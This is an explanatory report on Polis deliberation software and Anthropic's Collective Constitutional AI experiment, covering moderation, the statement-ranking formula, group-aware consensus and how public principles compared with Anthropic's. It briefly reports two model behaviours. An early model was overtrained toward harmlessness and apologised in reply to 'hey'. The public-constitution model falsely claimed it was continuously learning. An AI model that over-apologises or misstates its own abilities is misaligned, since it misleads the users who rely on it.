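Gelauff could establish the country for 82 of the conversations. Slovakia had 22, all from one organisation, DEMDIS. The United States had 12, New Zealand and the Philippines seven each, and Japan six. Taiwan is not among the ten most common countries, which illustrates the limits of the sample. Gelauff could find only conversations whose conveners had published their data. No index of Polis conversations exists, and anyone can run the software on a private server. His figures describe how people use Polis,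 but they cannot show how common it is in any country or whether a convener had heard of vTaiwan.

The median conversation lasted 11 days and had 332 participants. What Could BG Be? had more than 20 times as many. The largest conversation in the collection was for Aufstehen, a left-wing movement in Germany. In 2018 it asked its early supporters what it should stand for, and more than 33,000 took part. Austria's Klimarat, a citizens' assembly on climate policy, met over six weekends in 2022 and ran five Polis conversations alongside its meetings, with more than 5,000 participants.

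A typical participant casts 28 votes in about four minutes, which is not long enough to weigh a policy, and only 8.5 percent of participants can be shown to return for a second session. In Taiwan's Uber consultation, the negotiating took place at the broadcast meeting.

### What the organisers decide

Conveners wrote a median of 23 seed statements before voting opened. The moderator's seeds in the Uber consultation had raised the suspicion that organisers plant the agreement they later find. Gelauff's figures make this less likely as a general pattern, because majorities agreed with 70 percent of the seed statements, compared with 84 percent of the statements participants wrote. Seeds still influence which subjects people think about.

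Moderation gives conveners more control. About half of them used a strict setting that hides new statements until the convener approves them. Across the collection, conveners rejected about 45 percent of participants' statements, although a few large conversations raise this figure. Participants never learn whether a moderator accepted or rejected their statement.

Some rejected statements had already collected votes, and these had drawn about nine percentage points less agreement than comparable ones. Most of the gap came from people passing rather than disagreeing, which suggests that moderators were mainly removing statements that voters found confusing or irrelevant. Removing them still raises the average agreement among the remaining statements. When a convener rejects a statement before anyone votes on it, there is no evidence of what the public would have thought.

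Admitting more statements also has the drawback that participants vote on a smaller share of them. The median participant voted on 93 percent of the available statements in conversations with a short list, but on 15 percent in those with a long, growing list.

### What the software decides

Since nobody can vote on everything in a long conversation, the order of statements matters. Polis draws the next statement at random, but some statements have a better chance than others. Gelauff worked out their weights from the source code:

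$$\text{priority} = \left[(1-p)\,(E+1)\,a\,\left(1+8\cdot 2^{-S/5}\right)\right]^2$$

Here $S$ is the number of responses so far, $A$ is the number of "agree" votes and $P$ is the number of passes. The terms $a=(A+1)/(S+2)$ and $p=(P+1)/(S+2)$ are roughly the shares of people who agreed and who passed. $E$ is the statement's distance from the centre of the opinion map, which is large if the statement divides people. The last factor favours new statements, falling from 9 before anyone votes to 5 after five responses and 3 after ten.

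Agreement raises a statement's priority, but disagreement does not. Suppose ten people have voted on each of two statements that are equally far from the centre. If all ten agreed with the first and all ten disagreed with the second, $a$ is 11/12 for the first and 1/12 for the second. The first value is 11 times as high, so after squaring, Polis is 121 times as likely to show the first statement next. If eight agreed with the first and two with the second, and nobody passed, Polis is still nine times as likely to show the first. A statement can also lose priority early because its first few readers happen to pass.

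This ordering directs more votes to popular statements, so participants spend more of their few minutes on statements that most people like, but it does not change how anyone votes on a given statement. Before January 2018, Polis gave every statement the same chance of being shown, so the formula did not contribute to the agreement in the 2015 Uber consultation. A programming error restored equal chances from March 2025 to July 2026 and could have affected the last weeks of Bowling Green's second vote, which opened in February 2025. Gelauff suggests comparing conversations from before and during the error to measure how much agreement the formula produces.

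The opinion groups are also partly a product of the software. Polis always reports between two and five groups, so it would divide even a public that agreed on nearly everything. It found exactly two groups in three quarters of the conversations, but because two is the minimum, this is weak evidence that the public was split into two camps.

Outsiders also cannot reproduce the groups from the published data. Polis recalculates them as votes come in, starting each time from the previous result, but the downloadable files contain only the final state. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch under otherwise identical rules, he got the same number of groups in 70 of 112 conversations, more in 33 and fewer in nine. He argues only that the same votes can support different groupings, not that his numbers are better.

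How much this matters for a claim of consensus depends on how wide the agreement is. If 95 percent of voters approve a statement and one opinion group contains 40 percent of all voters, at least 87.5 percent of that group must approve, even if every opponent belongs to it. With 75 percent overall approval, the group's approval could be as low as 37.5 percent, so the statement could pass or fail the test of group-informed consensus depending on how the software divides voters into groups. This objection applies to the many Bowling Green ideas that only just reached 80 percent approval, but not to the seven points that almost all participants approved in the Uber consultation.

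Gelauff advises conveners to clean the data and run their own analysis after voting closes. He also cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which participants from a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary based on the mathematics of voting than by Polis's own summary.

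## Public input into an AI model's rules, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude language models, asked about 1,000 Americans on Polis what rules a chatbot should follow. It then trained an experimental model on their answers. Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-governmental organisation that tries to give the public a say in how companies develop AI. CIP was already working with Taiwan's government.

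### CIP and the alignment assemblies

Divya Siddarth, one of CIP's founders, came across Taiwan's example during the pandemic. In Possible's *Audrey Tang and Divya Siddarth on Outfitting Democracy for the AI Era*, a podcast episode, she recounts how her work on Covid-19 led her to Tang's and made her want to try the same methods in other places. In 2023 CIP began a series of public consultations on AI under the name "alignment assemblies". ("Alignment" is the research field's word for making an AI system behave as people intend.)

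Accounts of how the assemblies began differ slightly. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) writes in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that it created them. Tang has said that Taiwan and CIP launched them jointly in March 2023, during the Summit for Democracy. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (2023) announced its official partnership on 25 May, so Tang may have helped to present the idea before the ministry joined.

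Taiwan's assemblies that year combined a Polis conversation with face-to-face workshops in Taipei and Tainan, much as vTaiwan had combined online voting with meetings. *Digital Democracy in the Age of AI*, a post by the Taiwanese government's digital innovation unit, PDIS, presents the assemblies as the next stage of the country's work with Polis and lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the partners.

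OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, held its assembly first. In June 2023 it worked with CIP to survey 1,000 Americans using All Our Ideas, a program for ranking competing values such as honesty and harmlessness. The respondents also set the agenda for an online forum, according to Tang. OpenAI also asked Taiwan directly for advice. In Marchant, Zaremba and Tang, a transcript on the ministry's website, OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba asks where systems like Polis work and where they fail, because the company was considering whether a broader group of people could decide questions of AI policy.

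### Recruiting, voting and moderation

Anthropic trains Claude with Constitutional AI, a method in which the developer writes a list of principles, called the constitution. During training, a grader model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the model being trained learns from these choices. Anthropic's employees wrote the 58 principles in use in 2023, borrowing from sources such as the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) replaced that list with one from the public and report the results in *Collective Constitutional AI*. An Anthropic blog post of the same name, from October 2023, gives a candid account of the judgement calls involved.

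A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. Participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Pilot participants who had not passed this screening were often confused and submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues did not expect the screening to bias the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of ChatGPT takes much less interest than reading about and discussing generative AI, so the panel is better described as a sample of Americans already following the subject.

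The researchers wrote 21 seed statements, seven of which came from Anthropic's constitution. They also changed Polis so that participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The paper gives an average of 34 votes per person, but the totals work out to 38 per person and 34 per statement.

CIP moderated the statements alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant or technically infeasible, along with those about product features. For example, it dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. Where it could, it reworded statements instead of deleting them.

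Only 275 statements remained, a loss of three quarters, which is far above the 45 percent that Gelauff found across Polis conversations. Huang and colleagues do not say how many statements were removed under each criterion. Even if every vote had gone to the remaining statements, they would have averaged about 139 votes each.

### Choosing statements by group-informed consensus

Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups. The researchers then ranked the statements by group-informed consensus, which their paper calls "group-aware consensus". For a statement $s$ and a set of opinion groups $G$, the score is the product of the probabilities that a random member of each group agrees:

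$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

Huang and colleagues take this measure from Small and colleagues' paper on Polis. The software estimates each probability from the votes as

$$P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)\approx\frac{A_g+1}{N_g+2}$$

where $A_g$ is the number of people in the group who agreed and $N_g$ is the number who voted. The added 1 and 2 prevent a statement with very few votes from scoring exactly 0 or 1.

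Suppose everyone in two groups of 100 people votes. A statement with 80 supporters in one group and 60 in the other scores 81/102 × 61/102, or about 0.47. A statement with 95 supporters in one group and 20 in the other scores 96/102 × 21/102, or about 0.19. Most voters support the second statement, but multiplying the two fractions gives it a much lower score because its support in one group is weak.

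Scores in the experiment ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. The researchers counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution, then took the public's highest-scoring statements until those also contained 95 ideas. They chose this number because they knew training worked with a constitution of that size. The lowest score among the included statements was 0.723.

With two equally supportive groups, a statement needs about 85 percent agreement in each to score 0.723. This threshold is demanding and somewhat arbitrary, because it follows from the length of Anthropic's document and not from a view about how much agreement is enough. With three opinion groups, a statement with 85 percent support in each would score only 0.61, which is below the threshold.

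Three people then independently merged overlapping statements and settled their differences by discussion. Merging kept repeated ideas from gaining extra weight in training but also hid how often participants had raised the same point. Anthropic was "not sure" it had made the right trade-off. Finally, the researchers turned each statement into an instruction for the grader model. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The public constitution had 75 principles.

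### What the public asked for

The public's constitution and Anthropic's own share about half of their concepts. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints both in full. The public's constitution puts more emphasis on objectivity, balanced information and accessibility, and more often describes behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. It has no equivalent of Anthropic's warnings against giving the impression of medical authority. Some of its principles, such as preferring the response with "the most good qualities", are too vague to guide a choice between two answers.

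At least nine of the researchers' 21 seed statements appear in the public constitution, either nearly unchanged or merged with similar statements, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's own list. Anthropic's post gives a principle about human rights, equality and fair treatment as an example of similarity between the two documents, although the researchers had supplied it as a seed. The researchers thought the seeds were unlikely to have materially changed the result. Participants endorsed these ideas, but the two documents would probably have overlapped less without the seeds.

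The principle on disability more plausibly came from the public, because none of the seed statements mentioned disability. The researchers based it on three separate statements that an AI should be understanding of, and accessible to, people with disabilities.

The list excluded statements that divided the groups. Two of these were seed statements, one in favour of the AI putting the common good before individual preferences and the other in favour of the reverse. A chatbot will still get questions on which these values conflict, so excluding the statements left the decision to the model and its developer. The accepted principles can also conflict. One favours answers that go along with the user's questions "without filter", while another forbids advice on unlawful acts. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

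### How the two models compared

Anthropic trained two models the size of Claude Instant, its smaller model at the time. They differed only in their constitutions. The first versions were trained so heavily toward harmlessness that they answered "hey" with an apology for previous harmful responses, and the researchers had to reduce the weight of the harmlessness data.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
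|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The Elo scores come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the answer they preferred. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 22 points means winning about 53 of 100 comparisons. The paper calls this gap barely significant and treats it as favouring Anthropic's constitution, although its table labels the row "harmfulness", which would reverse the meaning. The earlier blog post reported no significant difference.

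The clearest improvement was in bias. On a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question lacks information, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with some of the largest reductions for disability and physical appearance. The researchers suggest that the emphasis on accessibility may explain the disability result. Anthropic described the overall difference in bias as clear but small.

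The public constitution did not change the model's political leaning. Both models' answers to opinion-poll questions were slightly closer to those of liberals than of conservatives. The public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, probably because it declined more often to give an opinion. The public model was more likely to answer factual questions that some people dispute. For example, it explained why the moon landings were real, while the other model replied that it had no view.

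A principle popular with participants, that an AI should learn from its mistakes, may also have had an unwelcome effect. When the researchers asked the public model whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and described itself as continuously learning. The other model answered, more accurately, that its training had fixed its knowledge. This is only one exchange, but it suggests that a principle can lead a model to claim a quality it does not have.

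Huang and colleagues list several further limits:

- The sample was small and entirely American.
- Participants could not discuss the statements with each other and saw no examples of how a principle would change an answer.
- Every principle had equal weight, although people probably cared about some more than others.
- Both models trained on the same prompts, some of which had little to do with the public's principles.
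- No test measured directly whether a model followed its constitution.

### What Anthropic took from Taiwan

Neither the paper nor Anthropic's post mentions Taiwan or vTaiwan. The nearest passage in the post describes Polis as "used all over the world by governments, academics, independent media, and citizens". Both texts include thanks to Tang for "support and guidance", in a list that also names Colin Megill and Christopher Small of Polis. Anthropic's policy memo *Collective Constitutional AI*, published in December 2023, does not mention Taiwan either.

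Anthropic also says it chose Polis because CIP had used it in the alignment assemblies and because Anthropic had already worked with the Polis team on adding language models to the software. The project team had built a prototype with All Our Ideas but abandoned it at the last minute.

Tang has described a stronger connection, saying in a podcast interview with James Huang (Huang and Tang, 2026) that Anthropic ran the experiment "referencing what we had tried in Taiwan". This is wrong if "referencing" means citing, but well supported if it means that Taiwan's experience reached Anthropic through people: Siddarth took inspiration from Tang, CIP counted the experiment as an alignment assembly, and Taiwan's government was a partner in those assemblies. In a conversation with Jigsaw's Yasmin Green, Tang described the experiment as producing a constitution "co-created by around 1,000 statistically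 representative Americans". Tang has also traced the contact back to earlier talks at OpenAI with the team that later founded Anthropic.

Tang has sometimes overstated the results. In one talk, Tang said Anthropic had shown that its researchers' constitution "pales in comparison" with the people's, but the public's model was slightly less biased, equally capable and no more helpful. On another occasion, Tang described the public's model as "equally capable, but even more fair", which fits the evidence much better. In the 2026 interview, Tang returned to the stronger claim and said that user satisfaction was "much better", but the people who compared the models found little difference between them.

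The experiment kept more of vTaiwan's software than of its process. It improved on vTaiwan in one respect, because Anthropic recruited a panel with known demographics, whereas vTaiwan and Bowling Green relied on whoever chose to take part. But participants only voted and wrote statements. Affected groups had no meeting where they could question Anthropic's researchers or work through their disagreements, as Uber and the taxi companies had done. The participants' rules were used to train a chatbot, as participants had been told, but Anthropic did not commit to using them in Claude. Anthropic published its data and explained its choices, which made the process easy to criticise but gave participants no power over the outcome.

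### From one principle in Claude 3 to a new constitution

When Anthropic launched the Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from this research encouraging respect for disability rights. It announced no other additions from the public's list.

Tang has embellished this as well. In the interview with Huang and Tang, Tang gave "do not assume everyone walks on two legs" as an example of wording that went into Claude, and said that participants included wheelchair users or people who knew them. The 75 principles contain no such sentence. A sample of 1,000 adults very likely included such people, but the published demographics do not cover disability. Both constitutions are consistent with Tang's broader argument that Anthropic's own authors had missed disability and the public noticed.

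In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), a long document that explains the values and character it wants Claude to have (Fortune, 2026). The lead authors are Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, followed by Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Holden Karnofsky, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. The acknowledgements include Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted 15 people from outside Anthropic among them, two of whom are Catholic clergy.

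Inviting experts to comment on a draft is different from asking a cross-section of the public to write and vote on rules. Anthropic is typical of AI companies, whose employees, according to the American law and security publication Lawfare, still write most of these documents with some outside consultation.

### Taiwan's next assembly and later proposals

Taiwan borrowed from Anthropic in turn. In a digital ministry transcript (Turan, Tang and Hsueh), Tang says the government was using recordings of the Taipei and Tainan workshops to "constitutionally align" TAIDE, a Taiwanese language model. Tang's visitor, Vehbi Deger Turan, took this to mean Anthropic's method.

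In 2024 the ministry held an online assembly on fraud and the reliability of information. It sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and chose 447 volunteers to mirror the population. They talked by video in rooms of about ten while, according to Tang, small language models combined their ideas. Tang, still the minister, had promised to put whatever they agreed on into a draft law. They proposed that platforms verify advertisers' identities and share liability for losses from fraudulent advertisements. According to Tang, the law's measures took effect in January 2025, and advertisements for investment scams and impersonation fell by more than 94 percent that year. The figure comes from the ministry responsible for the policy. Unlike Anthropic's panel, the participants discussed the issues with one another and had a prior commitment from the body that would act on the result.

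Tang left the ministry that May and planned to join CIP, New Public's *How Taiwan is leading the way in digital democracy* reported. By April 2026, Tang was also Taiwan's cyber ambassador and a fellow at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, according to Tang's 2026 testimony to Canada's Senate, *A Good Enough Ancestor*. Tang and CIP have since worked on Weval, a website where community organisations can record which of a model's answers served people badly and describe a better one. The 2023 participants, by contrast, never saw specific answers. Companies can ignore the evidence Weval gives them.

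Others want the public to have a permanent role. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposed a "People's AI Constitution Council" in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026), and interviewed Tang that October for *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026). *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, a Noema essay by one of Tang's co-authors, favours face-to-face deliberation in as many countries as possible, leading to a global citizens' assembly. But it warns that AI may be advancing too fast to wait for one.
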